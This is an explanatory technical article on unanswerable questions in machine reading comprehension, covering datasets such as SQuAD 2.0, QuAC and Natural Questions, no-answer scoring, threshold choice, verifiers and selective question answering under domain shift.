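Two datasets of conversations about a text show that people ask more unanswerable questions when they cannot read the text. In CoQA, the person asking could read it, and *Learn to Resolve Conversational Dependency* (2021) reports that 1.3% of the questions are unanswerable. In QuAC, only the person answering could read it, and about 20% of the questions are unanswerable.

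Yatskar sorted the unanswerable questions from 50 passages in each dataset by what was wrong with them:

| | SQuAD 2.0 | QuAC |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical or invented names ("entity salad") | 21.3% | 5.5% |
| False premise | 21.3% | 0% |
| Wrong topic | 13.5% | 16.4% |
| Missing information | 16.1% | 71.2% |
| Opposite of something in the passage | 16.1% | 0% |
| Answerable after all | 10.9% | 6.8% |

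A question has a false premise when it makes a claim that the passage contradicts, such as asking when a correlation is positive when the passage describes it as strictly negative. Other questions are unanswerable because the passage lacks the information, as when someone asks for January's record high and an article on extreme temperatures doesn't give it. SQuAD 2.0 mostly tests whether a model can detect confused questions, while QuAC tests whether it can detect that a fact is absent, a problem that a search product encounters far more often. CoQA is almost useless for testing abstention because the sample contained only five unanswerable questions, two of them mislabelled.

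### What makes real questions unanswerable

Asai and Choi (2021), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, measured how much of the difficulty of real questions comes from deciding whether to answer. They gave a strong reader model for Natural Questions the correct answer type (a short answer, a paragraph only, or no answer), the paragraph that contained the answer, or both.

| | F1 for finding the paragraph | F1 for the short answer |
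|---|---|---|
| No hints | 75.8 | 57.4 |
| Correct answer type | 84.6 | 62.5 |
| Correct paragraph | | 62.4 |
| Both | | 68.3 |
| One human annotator | 73.4 | 57.5 |

Giving the reader the answer type, and no other hint, raised its score by about 9 points for finding the paragraph and 5 points for short answers. With the same hint, a reader for TyDi QA improved from 65.2 to 78.5 on paragraphs, close to a human annotator's 79.9. These readers could usually rank the right paragraph first, but they lost much of their score by answering when they should have abstained or abstaining when they should have answered.

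Asai and Choi then trained a classifier to predict answerability from the question alone. Its accuracy was 72.7% on Natural Questions, 70.2% on TyDi QA and 63.0% on SQuAD 2.0, compared with 58.9%, 58.2% and 50.0% for always guessing the more common label. They took the SQuAD 2.0 accuracy as a sign that the crowdworkers' questions closely resemble answerable ones. But the classifier beat guessing by 12 to 14 points on every dataset, so by that measure, wording predicts answerability about as well for SQuAD 2.0 questions as for real ones.

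Of 50 unanswerable questions from Natural Questions that were easy to spot, 32% were too vague or were not proper questions. Another 14% asked for something complicated that one paragraph rarely provides, such as a list of the world's top ten air defence systems.

Full readers, which also saw the text, judged answerability correctly for 94.1% of questions in SQuAD 2.0 but only 82.5% in Natural Questions and 79.4% in TyDi QA. The Natural Questions figure is close to that of individual annotators, who matched the majority label only 85.6% of the time. On TyDi QA, annotators matched it 94.0% of the time, so the reader had more room to improve.

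To find out why the questions had no answer, Asai and Choi and their annotators examined 800 of them, 450 from Natural Questions and 350 from TyDi QA in five languages. They searched the web for each answer and recorded the cause:

| Cause | Natural Questions | TyDi QA, range over languages |
|---|---|---|
| A simple fact that the page lacks | 25% | 50–74% |
| A complex question that no one paragraph fully answers | 20% | 0–11% |
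| Facts spread over several paragraphs or pages | 6% | 0–32% |
| Ill-defined question | 38% | 2–14% |
| False premise | 3% | 0–6% |
| Annotators missed the answer | 8% | 1–18% |

The main cause of unanswerable questions in TyDi QA was that the search had returned the wrong page. For example, a Japanese question about how old the football coach Vince Lombardi was when he died came with an article about a voice actor, although Japanese Wikipedia has a page on Lombardi. The unanswerable label is still correct for a reader model that sees only the voice actor's page. But the fix for the whole system is better search, and a developer who counts the abstention as a success may never notice that the search failed.

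Other labels depend on the task's rules. Natural Questions counts a question as unanswerable if the facts needed to answer it are in two different paragraphs, so a system that can combine paragraphs may lose credit for a correct answer. Clark and colleagues removed tables and information boxes from the TyDi QA articles. Of the 23 simple facts missing in the Russian sample, 10 were in a table or box on the original page. Anyone who restores the tables and boxes has to relabel those questions.

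The last row of the table covers answerable questions that were mislabelled as unanswerable. One was about who played Will Smith's girlfriend in *Independence Day*, although the answer, Vivica A. Fox, was on the page. All the annotators had agreed that each of the 800 questions was unanswerable, so agreement did not guarantee a correct label. The Natural Questions reader was marked wrong on 48.6% of the mislabelled questions, in some cases because it had found the right answer.

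The reader's error rate was 7.2% on ill-defined questions and 24.1% on questions about simple facts missing from the page. The second kind of error often occurred because the page contained a plausible answer. When the question was who sang "Angel of My Life" and the page was about the song "My Life", the reader returned Billy Joel. A test set full of ill-defined questions would therefore make the reader look much more reliable than it is.

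Questions labeled answerable can also turn out to be unanswerable. In *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?*, Rosenthal, Bornea and colleagues (2021) asked annotators to find evidence for yes/no questions that already had a recorded answer. Most annotators marked 17 of 127 questions from TyDi QA unanswerable, and 48 of 247 from BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions. Abstaining on these questions inflates a system's measured over-abstention rate.

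### Generating more training questions

A program can be trained on SQuAD 2.0 to write unanswerable questions. In *Learning to Ask Unanswerable Questions for Machine Reading Comprehension*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2019) paired answerable questions with unanswerable ones when the same span was the correct answer to the first and a plausible but wrong answer to the second. For example, "Victoria Department of Education" is the correct answer when the question asks which organization runs the public schools in Victoria, but only a plausible one when it asks which runs the waste management. They found 20,240 such pairs, which differed by 3.5 edits on average, and used them to train a network to turn answerable questions into unanswerable ones.

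The network wrote 69,090 new questions. Adding them to the training data raised the smaller BERT model's F1 on SQuAD 2.0 from 77.4 to 79.3. Questions made by rule-based edits raised it to 78.5, and questions taken from other articles raised it to 77.8. But raters judged 65% of the network's questions unanswerable, compared with 95% of the crowdworkers'. More than half of the network's questions relied on an added negation, which reinforces an existing cue in SQuAD 2.0, where the word "never" signals that a question is unanswerable.

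Gautam and colleagues returned to simple rules with a program of less than 150 lines. It replaces a word in a question with its antonym, or a name with another name of the same type from the passage. Training the larger BERT with name swaps raised F1 from 81.2 to 83.6, while training it with Zhu and colleagues' questions gave 81.0. Zhu and colleagues had reported a gain of 1.7 points for the same model, but they finished training on the original data alone, which may have limited the damage from wrong labels. Gautam and colleagues used ordinary training.

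Both projects found rules useful for training, although rule-edited questions had been the easiest to detect in Rajpurkar and colleagues' comparison. These results are compatible because even a question too easy for a test can teach a model to compare the names in the question with those in the passage.

Every method in Gautam and colleagues' comparison made BERT somewhat worse on answerable questions, but 5,000 name swaps greatly improved its results on unanswerable questions with little loss on answerable ones. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) used 8,000 generated examples and reported no significant improvement from adding more. Stronger models gain less from extra questions. The larger RoBERTa scored 88.8 without them and 88.6 with name swaps.

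### Matched pairs

A developer can instead keep the question and delete the information needed to answer it from the passage. This produces a matched pair in which the question is answerable from the original passage but not from the edited one. Because the question is identical in both cases, its wording can't reveal the label.

Aperstein, Gottlib and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Semantic Text Relations*, used GPT-4.1 to rewrite SQuAD passages so that chosen questions lost their answers and the others kept theirs. A language model also checked whether the questions could be answered before and after the edit, so the labels' accuracy depends on its judgement. If the edit removes the only date in a passage, a reader can reject a "when" question simply because no date remains. Developers can avoid this by keeping only pairs in which the shortened passage still contains a plausible but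 wrong answer.

*AbstentionOPSD* (2026) tested what a model learns from an unanswerable example by training on two versions of a maths problem about a payphone. One version omitted the sentence that gave the initial rate, and training on it made a model abstain more often on other unanswerable problems. Training on the other version, which included the sentence but was otherwise identical, did not produce this improvement. The missing fact must therefore have caused the improvement, rather than the problem's subject or the rest of its wording.

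In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) deleted single examples from 53 UK Linguistics Olympiad puzzles. Each puzzle lists example phrases in an unfamiliar language with their English translations, then gives new phrases to translate. Their *Question Damage Score* counts how many questions need a word that appears in only one example. In a puzzle on the Pali language, only the third example contains *hoti* ("is"), so deleting it leaves two questions without a word they need. In 46 of the 53 puzzles, at least one deletion left a question without a word it needed.

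Three language models were told to reply "N/A" if the examples were insufficient. Of the puzzles each model had answered in full form, GPT-5.4 abstained on none after the most damaging deletion, Gemini 3 Flash on two, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on eleven. But Claude also abstained on ten such puzzles after a random deletion, which often removed nothing important, so its abstentions did not correspond to how damaging the deletion was.

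This does not prove that the models were guessing. A solver can sometimes rebuild a missing word from related forms, and the score does not account for that. The puzzles are also public, so the models may have seen the answers in training. On 21 puzzles, Gemini judged a shortened version unsolvable but did at least as well on it as on the original. For extraction, a developer can reduce the risk that a model has already seen the answers by making pairs from private or newly written documents.

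### What a test set should contain

For a search product, the best test questions come from its own query logs, paired with the passages its search actually returns. Annotators should judge each question against exactly the text the reading model receives, including any tables. They should also record whether the answer exists elsewhere in the collection, so the developer can tell a search failure from a question the collection cannot answer. The shares of answerable and unanswerable questions should match the logs rather than copy the even split in SQuAD 2.0's test set, which was a design choice.

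For a system that answers from one contract or medical record, users should write the questions before they see the document, as the physicians did for Sinha and McDonald's radiology test. These questions may include few near misses, where the document has the right clause for the wrong party or the right measurement on the wrong date. Answering from a near miss can be a serious error, so the developer should add edited questions and matched pairs that target near misses, and report their results separately.

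The developer also has to decide which questions the system should decline to answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025) distinguishes six situations: nobody knows the answer, the question has a false premise, the information may be out of date, the answer is a matter of opinion, the context lacks a detail, or the user's intention is unclear. Questions with a missing detail clearly belong in a test of extraction. If the user's intention is unclear, a follow-up question may be more useful than "no answer", and scoring the two cases together would hide this difference.

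Two checks can catch many faults before anyone relies on the results. A classifier that sees only the questions should do little better than always guessing the more common label. If it does much better, the wording reveals the label, and adding answerable questions with words like "never" will help. A second person should review every apparent false answer, since some will be correct answers to mislabelled questions.

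Finally, the test needs enough unanswerable questions to measure how often a system wrongly answers them. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, had ten in each run of 100. One system refused all ten, but it also refused 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable questions. A system that answers 26% of unanswerable questions in the long run would still refuse all ten about one time in twenty. Measuring a false-answer rate of around 20% to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 unanswerable questions, or about 250 of each type if the developer wants that precision for every type.

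## Teaching a reader to abstain and setting the threshold

To let a reader abstain, developers add "no answer" as a candidate answer and train the reader on both answerable and unanswerable questions. They choose a *threshold*, the margin by which the best span's score must exceed the no-answer score for the system to return that span. Some systems also have a *verifier*, a second model or step that checks whether the passage supports the proposed answer.

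### A score for "no answer"

In *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) used a reader to fill in a database, so it had to be able to return nothing. They turned each missing entry into a question, such as "Who is Angela Merkel married to?", and ran the reader on single sentences, many of which did not contain the answer. In half of the training examples, they paired the question with a sentence about something else, such as Merkel's career.

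They changed the reader BiDAF by appending a single number, b, to the passage tokens' start scores and to their end scores. Training adjusts b along with the rest of the network. Softmax then gives the extra entry in each list a probability. The product of these two probabilities is the probability of "no answer", and the reader abstains when it is higher than the probability of the best span.

The extra entry makes the probabilities depend on the overall level of the scores. In the "Bald Eagle Protection Act" example, the four words have start scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0 and end scores of 0, 0, 0 and 2. If b is 1, the full phrase has a probability of 0.32 and "no answer" has 0.04, so the reader returns the phrase. If all eight scores drop by 5, "no answer" rises to 0.95 and the reader abstains. Without b, the same drop left the probabilities unchanged.

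Levy and colleagues checked 40 unanswerable questions by hand. In 14 of them, the accompanying sentence contained a plausible answer. For example, one question was whom John McCain had married, and the sentence named Sarah Palin as his running mate. The reader answered two of those 14 questions and one of the other 26.

Clark and Gardner replaced the fixed number with a score, z, that the network computes for each pair of question and passage. The network averages its token vectors twice, weighted first by the start probabilities and then by the end probabilities, so the tokens most likely to start or end the answer count most. It computes a third average with weights it learns separately, and a small two-layer network turns the three averages into z.

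The loss for z follows from the reader's ordinary loss. Let s(i) be the start score of token i and g(j) the end score of token j, and suppose the correct span runs from token k to token m. Then

loss = −ln(e^s(k) / Σ e^s(i)) − ln(e^g(m) / Σ e^g(j))

Adding two logarithms multiplies the fractions inside them, and multiplying e^s(k) by e^g(m) adds the exponents. The loss is therefore also

loss = −ln(e^(s(k) + g(m)) / Σ e^(s(i) + g(j)))

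where the sum runs over every pair of a start i and an end j. In this form each pair is a candidate with the score s(i) + g(j), so "no answer" can join the list as one more candidate with the score z. If T stands for the sum over all pairs, the loss on an answerable question becomes

loss = −ln(e^(s(k) + g(m)) / (e^z + T))

and the loss on an unanswerable question is

loss = −ln(e^z / (e^z + T))

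Clark and Gardner's paper prints the exponent as the product of the start and end scores. This must be a slip, since the derivation gives a sum and the paper defines a span's score as a sum. Code that uses the printed formula will score some bad spans highly, because a start and an end that both score −3 have a product of +9.

In the four-word example, the full phrase scores 4 and T is 107.9. If z is also 4, the phrase and "no answer" each have a probability of 0.34. The question about the treaty's name is unanswerable, so the loss is −ln 0.34, or about 1.09. Training reduces the loss by raising z and lowering the span scores. Raising z alone to 7 would increase the probability of "no answer" to 0.91 and cut the loss to 0.09. On an answerable question, training lowers z and raises the score of the correct span.

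This option barely lowers performance when every question has an answer. Clark and Gardner's reader scored 80.7 F1 on ordinary SQuAD with it and 80.8 without. As they acknowledged, the scores still contain a free constant, but it cancels out when z is subtracted from the best span's score, so that difference is safer to compare between paragraphs.

### BERT's empty span

BERT places a special marker, the classification token, in front of every question and passage. Devlin and colleagues treated this token as an empty span. For an unanswerable question, the classification token is both the correct start and the correct end, so the ordinary loss works without modification and the network needs no additional parameters. If C is the vector that BERT produces for this token, then

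no-answer score = (start vector · C) + (end vector · C)

C depends on the whole input, so this score varies with the question and the passage, as z does. The reader finds the best ordinary span and returns it if

best span score > no-answer score + threshold

and abstains otherwise. The best span's score minus the no-answer score is the *margin*, and a higher threshold makes the reader abstain more often. Devlin and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on the SQuAD 2.0 development set.

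A reader can also learn abstention as a separate label. In *Towards Interpretable and Reliable Reading Comprehension*, Nishida, Nishida and colleagues (2021) built a system that selects evidence sentences and then answers from those alone. During training, they changed the correct answer to "Can Not Answer" whenever the selected sentences were missing some of the evidence.

### Choosing a threshold

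An invented test set has six questions. Three are answerable, with margins of 5, 2 and −1, and the reader's spans for them would score F1 of 1, 0.8 and 1 if the system returned them. The other three are unanswerable, with margins of 3, 0.5 and −4. On these, abstaining scores 1 and answering scores 0.

| Threshold | Margins of the answered questions | Mean F1 | False-answer rate | Over-abstention rate |
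|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 5, 2, −1, 3, 0.5 | 63.3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 1 | 5, 2, 3 | 63.3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 5 | 66.7 | 0 | 2/3 |

Thresholds of −2 and 1 give the same F1, although the system answers nearly every question at −2 and abstains on half of them at 1. F1 is highest at a threshold of 4, where the system abstains on two of the three questions it could have answered. A developer who maximises F1 would choose that threshold, perhaps without noticing the lost answers.

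A threshold of 0, which returns the highest-scoring candidate, gets an F1 of only 46.7 here. A system that never abstains gets the same score, and one that always abstains gets 50.

Changing the threshold doesn't require retraining. The developer runs the reader once, records the margin for every question and sorts the margins. All thresholds between two neighbouring margins give the same results, so six questions leave only seven options, and the developer can work out both error rates for each. The developer can then choose a threshold that meets a given limit. If the limit is a false-answer rate of one third, the lowest threshold that meets it is 0.5, which keeps two of the three good answers.

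### When answering pays

SQuAD 2.0's scoring implies a rule for when to answer. Let p be the probability that the question is answerable, and let f be the F1 that the reader's span can expect if it is. Answering earns f when the question is answerable and nothing otherwise, for an expected score of p × f. Abstaining earns 1 when the question is unanswerable, for an expected score of 1 − p. Answering is better when

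p × f > 1 − p, which means p > 1 / (1 + f)

If a reader's span is certain to be right whenever the question is answerable (f = 1), it should answer when the question is more likely than not to be answerable (p > 0.5). With f = 0.5, it should answer only when p exceeds 0.67. So if F1 is all that counts, a reader that often returns partial answers should abstain more. For "LAAB Crew", which scored 0.57 against the longer reference, p must exceed 0.64. Under exact match, f is the chance of matching the reference perfectly, and the reader should abstain even more readily.

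A single threshold can't implement this rule exactly because it requires the same margin for every question, whether the reader has high confidence in the answer's exact boundaries or only in the sentence that contains it.

The rule also assumes that a false answer costs no more than the point it fails to earn. In a hospital it might cost much more. Suppose each false answer carries an additional penalty c. The expected score for answering falls to p × f − (1 − p) × c, and answering is better when

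p > (1 + c) / (1 + c + f)

| Expected F1 if answerable | No penalty | c = 1 | c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

The 1 in "1 + c" is the credit that SQuAD 2.0 gives for abstaining correctly, and a developer can change that value too. In a web search that shows ordinary results below the extracted answer, users gain little when the reader abstains, and a wrong answer does them little harm. If a correct abstention is worth 0.2 and there is no penalty, a reader with f = 1 should answer whenever p exceeds 0.17. Only the sum of the credit and the penalty affects the decision, so the developer needs only one number, which should come from the people who will use the answers.

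To apply the rule, the developer has to convert the margin into a probability. One way is to group held-out questions with similar margins and calculate the share of answerable questions in each group. If 70% of the questions with margins between 1 and 2 are answerable, then p is about 0.7 for a new question in that range, provided the new questions resemble the held-out ones.

### The share of unanswerable questions

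SQuAD 2.0 has a smaller share of unanswerable questions in its training set than in its development set, and that difference alone changes which questions the reader should answer.

The correction is simple to calculate with odds. The odds that a question is answerable are about 2 to 1 in the training set and 1 to 1 in the development set. Suppose a reader's probabilities are accurate for the training mix and it assigns p = 0.6 to a question, or odds of 1.5. In the development mix, the odds halve to 0.75 and p falls to 0.43. With f = 1, the reader should answer the question in the training mix and abstain in the development mix. In a product where only 10% of questions are unanswerable, the odds are 9 to 1, which is 4.5 times the training odds, so p for the same question rises to 0.87.

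Rajpurkar and colleagues found that tuning a threshold on the development set worked slightly better than returning the most probable candidate. They suggested that a possible reason was the different proportions of unanswerable questions in the training and test data. Levy and colleagues avoided this problem by using equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions in both training and testing.

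The proportion of answerable questions can greatly change which threshold is best. If 90% of the questions in the six-question example were answerable, with the same margins within each group, a threshold of −2 would give an F1 of 87.3, a threshold of 1 would give 60.7, and a threshold of 4, the best of the three on the balanced set, would give only 40.0. A threshold tuned on SQuAD 2.0 assumes that half of all questions have no answer, so a developer who downloads a reader with such a threshold should tune it again on questions in realistic proportions. Correcting for the proportions does not account for new kinds of text or question, which can distort the margins themselves.

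### Checking the proposed answer

A no-answer score compares "no answer" with the candidate spans but doesn't separately check the winning span. Hu, Wei and colleagues (2018) added this check in *Read + Verify*. They argued that the evidence against an answer usually lies in a few words. For example, for the SQuAD 2.0 question about the decline of rainforests, comparing the question with the one sentence about dinosaurs is enough to reject the plausible answer.

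Their system starts with a reader that has a no-answer score z and uses the joint loss described above (the paper repeats the misprinted product). They saw two weaknesses in that loss. Span scores and z share one softmax, so an overconfident span score lowers the probability of "no answer". The loss also does not train the reader to pick a candidate answer for an unanswerable question, although the verifier needs one to check.

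They added two further losses to deal with this. The span loss trains a second pair of start and end scores on all questions, treating the crowdworkers' plausible answers as correct for the unanswerable ones. The reader then averages the span probabilities from the two pairs. The no-answer loss puts z through a sigmoid and trains it to separate answerable from unanswerable questions without reference to any span.

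The verifier takes the question, the candidate answer and the sentence containing that answer, and produces its own probability that there is no answer. Hu and colleagues tried three designs. The first joins the texts into a single sequence and feeds it to GPT, OpenAI's 2018 language model. The second matches each word of the sentence with the most similar words of the question, and vice versa, and looks for differences. The third combines the two and was the most accurate when tested alone, at 76.2%, against 74.5% and 74.6% for the others. The full system averages the reader's and the verifier's no-answer probabilities and abstains if the average exceeds a threshold tuned for F1.

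These are the results on the SQuAD 2.0 development set:

| | F1 | Accuracy in judging answerability |
|---|---|---|
| Reader with the joint loss only | 67.5 | 71.4 |
| With the span loss | 66.1 | 69.8 |
| With the no-answer loss | 68.6 | 72.8 |
| With both losses | 69.1 | 73.1 |
| With both losses and the verifier | 71.5 | 77.1 |

The span loss hurt performance when used alone. It trains the reader to favour plausible answers, and without the other loss this preference may also affect the decision to answer. The verifier added 2.4 points to Hu and colleagues' own reader, but only 1.1 when that reader used ELMo, a set of pretrained word vectors that reflect the surrounding sentence. It added 4.4 points to Clark and Gardner's weaker reader.

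One would expect a verifier to reduce false answers. This one didn't. Hu and colleagues report each kind of error as a share of all questions, and dividing by the number of questions of each type gives the two error rates:

| | False-answer rate | Over-abstention rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reader with both losses | 20% | 34% |
| The same with the verifier | 24% | 23% |
| Reader with ELMo | 20% | 26% |
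| The same with the verifier | 21% | 22% |

Nearly all of the improvement came on answerable questions that the reader had previously declined to answer. Hu and colleagues concluded that the verifier is better at recognising answerable questions than unanswerable ones, but the choice of threshold could also explain the result. A more accurate verifier lets the developer reduce either false answers or unnecessary abstentions, and tuning the threshold for F1 happened to reduce the abstentions. A threshold that allowed more abstention might have produced fewer false answers from the same verifier.

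The researchers also read 50 of the full system's false answers. None involved a negated question, although negation accounts for 9% of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions. Antonyms accounted for 8% of the false answers, compared with 20% of the unanswerable questions, and impossible conditions for 14%, compared with 4%. The system was good at catching a single changed word, although some of that skill may come from negative words that give away SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions.

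### A separate judge of answerability

By 2020, pretrained encoders had improved so much that it was unclear whether a verifier was still worth having. Zhang, Yang and Zhao (2020), in *Retrospective Reader for Machine Reading Comprehension*, tested one on BERT and two of its successors, ALBERT and ELECTRA. They modelled their system, Retro-Reader, on a person who skims a text and then rereads it carefully.

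The skimming module is a complete encoder with a classifier on top. It reads the question and the passage and outputs an "unanswerable" score and an "answerable" score, and the system subtracts the second from the first. The careful module is an ordinary BERT-style reader with an additional loss for judging answerability. The system subtracts this module's best span score from its no-answer score, then uses the average of the two differences to decide whether to abstain.

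Both differences grow as the evidence for abstaining gets stronger, so the system should answer when their average is below the threshold. The paper prints the opposite rule, but its own example shows that this is a mistake. The passage ranks Southern California third among the most populated megalopolises in the United States, behind the Great Lakes and the Northeast, and the question asks for the second and third "after Southern California". The no-answer score is 1.73, the span's score is 0.03 and the threshold is −0.98. The difference of 1.70 is above the threshold, and Retro-Reader correctly abstained. ALBERT alone had returned the two regions that rank higher.

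Retro-Reader's two modules run in parallel, despite the comparison with rereading, and the skimming module never receives the proposed span. A survey, *Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020), therefore classifies Retro-Reader as "external parallel verification". The skimming module separately judges whether the question is answerable, whereas the verifier in *Read + Verify* checks a particular answer. Zhang and colleagues write that the parallel arrangement performed about as well as the two-stage one they had first imagined.

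On the SQuAD 2.0 development set, the effect depended on the encoder:

| | F1, answerable questions | Correct abstentions, unanswerable questions | F1, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with a threshold | 80.3 | 83.0% | 81.7 |
| With the skimming module | 79.4 | 84.8% | 82.1 |
| Full Retro-Reader | 79.6 | 85.2% | 82.5 |
| ALBERT with a threshold | 89.0 | 91.4% | 90.2 |
| With the skimming module | 88.7 | 92.4% | 90.6 |
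| Full Retro-Reader | 89.4 | 92.4% | 90.9 |

With BERT, the system abstained correctly more often but did somewhat worse on answerable questions, so part of the change is a shift from one error to the other. With ALBERT, it improved on both answerable and unanswerable questions, which is harder to attribute to a different threshold alone.

Retro-Reader has two encoders, though, and two models combined usually do better than one. Zhang and colleagues controlled for this by combining two ordinary ALBERT readers, which scored 90.6. More than half of the 0.7-point improvement therefore came from adding a second model of any kind. The remaining 0.3 points equal about 36 fully correct answers among the 11,873 development questions. The paper's significance tests compare Retro-Reader only with a single reader, so they don't rule out chance as the cause of the remaining 0.3 points.

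On NewsQA's CNN stories, Retro-Reader improved ALBERT's test F1 from 65.9 to 66.8 and ELECTRA's from 64.5 to 65.7. The gains are similar in size to those on SQuAD 2.0, which suggests that the method doesn't rely only on quirks of one dataset.

A design that takes less compute uses a single encoder with a separate output for answerability. Apel, Braude and colleagues (2023), in *MeeQA*, did this for questions asked in real meetings, about a quarter of which went unanswered in the transcript. They also weighted span errors during training. One part of the weight depends on the correct label, and another depends on the model's estimate of whether an answer exists. When a question is unanswerable and the model already predicts this, span errors hardly count.

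At test time, the system abstains only if the answerability estimate and the probability of the best span both fall below their thresholds. It therefore still answers when the answerability estimate is low but the best span has a high probability.

With DeBERTa as the encoder, the new loss raised the test score on unanswerable questions from 76.0 to 80.9 F1 and lowered the score on answerable ones from 75.9 to 74.3. Because most of the questions were answerable, the overall score fell slightly, from 75.9 to 75.2. ALBERT followed the same pattern, and BERT's overall score did not change. Apel and colleagues present the loss as superior over the whole dataset, which is true of their development set but not of their test set. The new loss may still be better for users who mind false answers more than missing ones, although raising the original model's threshold might have achieved the same result.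 A fair comparison would set both models to the same false-answer rate and compare their over-abstention.

### Scores on SQuAD 2.0 since 2018

Trained readers improved very quickly on SQuAD 2.0. The table gives their F1 on the hidden test set. The figures for XLNet, RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA, all encoders that followed BERT, come from Zhang and colleagues.

| System | Test F1 |
|---|---|
| Always abstaining | 48.9 |
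| Clark and Gardner's reader with ELMo, 2018 | 66.3 |
| *Read + Verify*, August 2018 | 74.2 |
| Best single system before BERT, December 2018 | 78.0 |
| BERT | 83.1 |
| XLNet | 89.1 |
| People | 89.5 |
| RoBERTa | 89.8 |
| ALBERT | 90.9 |
| ELECTRA | 91.4 |
| Retro-Reader with ELECTRA, April 2020 | 92.1 |
| IE-Net | 93.2 |

*SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) quotes the last figure, for historical comparison, as the best result on the official leaderboard. IE-Net is an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several models, so its score is not directly comparable with those of the single models above it.

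Better encoders account for most of the rise. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, replacing BERT with ALBERT under the same threshold rule added 8.5 points on the development set, while Retro-Reader added 0.8 points to BERT and 0.7 to ALBERT. It therefore makes sense to replace a weak encoder before building a verifier.

The human score of 89.5 is a fairly low standard. Rajpurkar and colleagues asked crowdworkers to spend about a minute on each question, collected an average of 4.8 responses per question, and took a majority vote, breaking ties in favour of answering and preferring shorter answers to longer ones. A reader that scores higher agrees with the reference labels more often than this vote did. That is an achievement, but some of the labels are wrong, and a careful person with more time might do better.

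The leaderboard also does not separate the two errors. About 51% of the test questions are answerable. A system with an overall F1 of 93.2 could score 90 on those and give false answers to about 3.5% of the unanswerable questions, or score 96 and give false answers to nearly 10%. These would be very different systems for someone choosing a reader for medical records. Every developer on the leaderboard could also choose the threshold on a development set that closely matched the test set. It had almost the same even mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, written by the same kind of crowdworker about the same kind of Wikipedia paragraph.

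## Checking abstention on new kinds of text and question

A reader that abstains well on SQuAD 2.0 may do badly on a company's contracts or a hospital's notes. Sometimes the threshold is wrong for the new data, and a developer can adjust it. In other cases the reader's scores no longer separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones, and no threshold will help.

### Why a threshold may not carry over

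The six invented questions had margins of 5, 2 and −1 for the answerable ones and 3, 0.5 and −4 for the unanswerable ones. A threshold of 4 produced no false answers. A new kind of text might raise every margin by 3, perhaps because its passages are longer and the best of many span scores tends to be higher. The same threshold would then let through margins of 8, 6 and 5, and the 6 belongs to an unanswerable question. Raising the threshold to 7 would restore the original results.

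Now suppose the scale stays the same but the new unanswerable questions have more plausible wrong answers, with margins of 6, 3 and 1. Any threshold high enough to reject the wrong answer with a margin of 6 also rejects all three good answers.

A measure called *AUROC* distinguishes these cases. It is the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one, so 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the original example, the answerable question has the higher margin in six of the nine pairs, for an AUROC of 0.67. Adding 3 to every margin leaves it at 0.67, but the more tempting answers lower it to 0.33. Changing the share of unanswerable questions does not affect AUROC either, but it moves the best threshold because it changes how often each error can occur.

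Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, found an internal signal in two language models that separated answerable from unanswerable questions on four datasets. The best threshold differed between datasets, and resetting it on the new data improved results by 2.7% to 23.7%. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* describes a fault that resetting the threshold can't repair. Classifiers trained on unanswerable questions without their passages reached AUROCs of 0.923 and 0.904 on SQuAD 2.0, compared with 0.947 and 0.934 for classifiers trained with the passages, even though the researchers had calibrated both kinds on the same examples.

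### Coverage and risk

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, studied *selective question answering*, in which a system answers only if its confidence reaches a threshold. *Coverage* is the share of questions the system answers, and *risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong.

A *risk-coverage curve* plots risk against coverage for every possible threshold. Suppose a reader answers five questions and, from its most to its least confident answer, is right, right, wrong, right and wrong:

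| Questions answered | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 33% |
| 4 | 80% | 25% |
| 5 | 100% | 40% |

The system can answer two of the five questions if users accept a risk of 20%, and four if they accept 25%. The area under the curve summarises all the thresholds in one number, with smaller being better, but coverage at the acceptable risk is more useful to a developer who already knows that risk. When some questions are unanswerable, the system should not aim for full coverage, because every answer to those questions adds to the risk.

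### Familiar and unfamiliar questions together

Kamath and colleagues trained BERT on SQuAD 1.1 and tested it on mixtures of 4,000 SQuAD questions and 4,000 questions from one of five other datasets, such as TriviaQA or NewsQA. BERT's answers exactly matched the reference for 81% of the SQuAD questions and for 18% to 48% of the others, depending on the dataset. Every question had an answer in its passage, so the system's task was to abstain when its own answer would be wrong.

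The simplest measure of confidence is the softmax probability of the best span. At a probability of about 0.6, the reader was right roughly 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on unfamiliar data. A single threshold for both must therefore either discard correct SQuAD answers or accept wrong answers to unfamiliar questions. This problem disappeared when all the test questions came from one source, and raw probabilities then did about as well as the more elaborate method below.

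That method adds a *calibrator*, a second model that predicts whether the reader's answer is correct. Kamath and colleagues used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its only inputs were the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the reader's five highest probabilities. They trained it on SQuAD and one other dataset, which was never the one used in the test. For example, they might train it with NewsQA and test it on TriviaQA. The results below are averages over all 20 such pairings.

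| | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Raw probability, reader also trained on the practice dataset | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the practice dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
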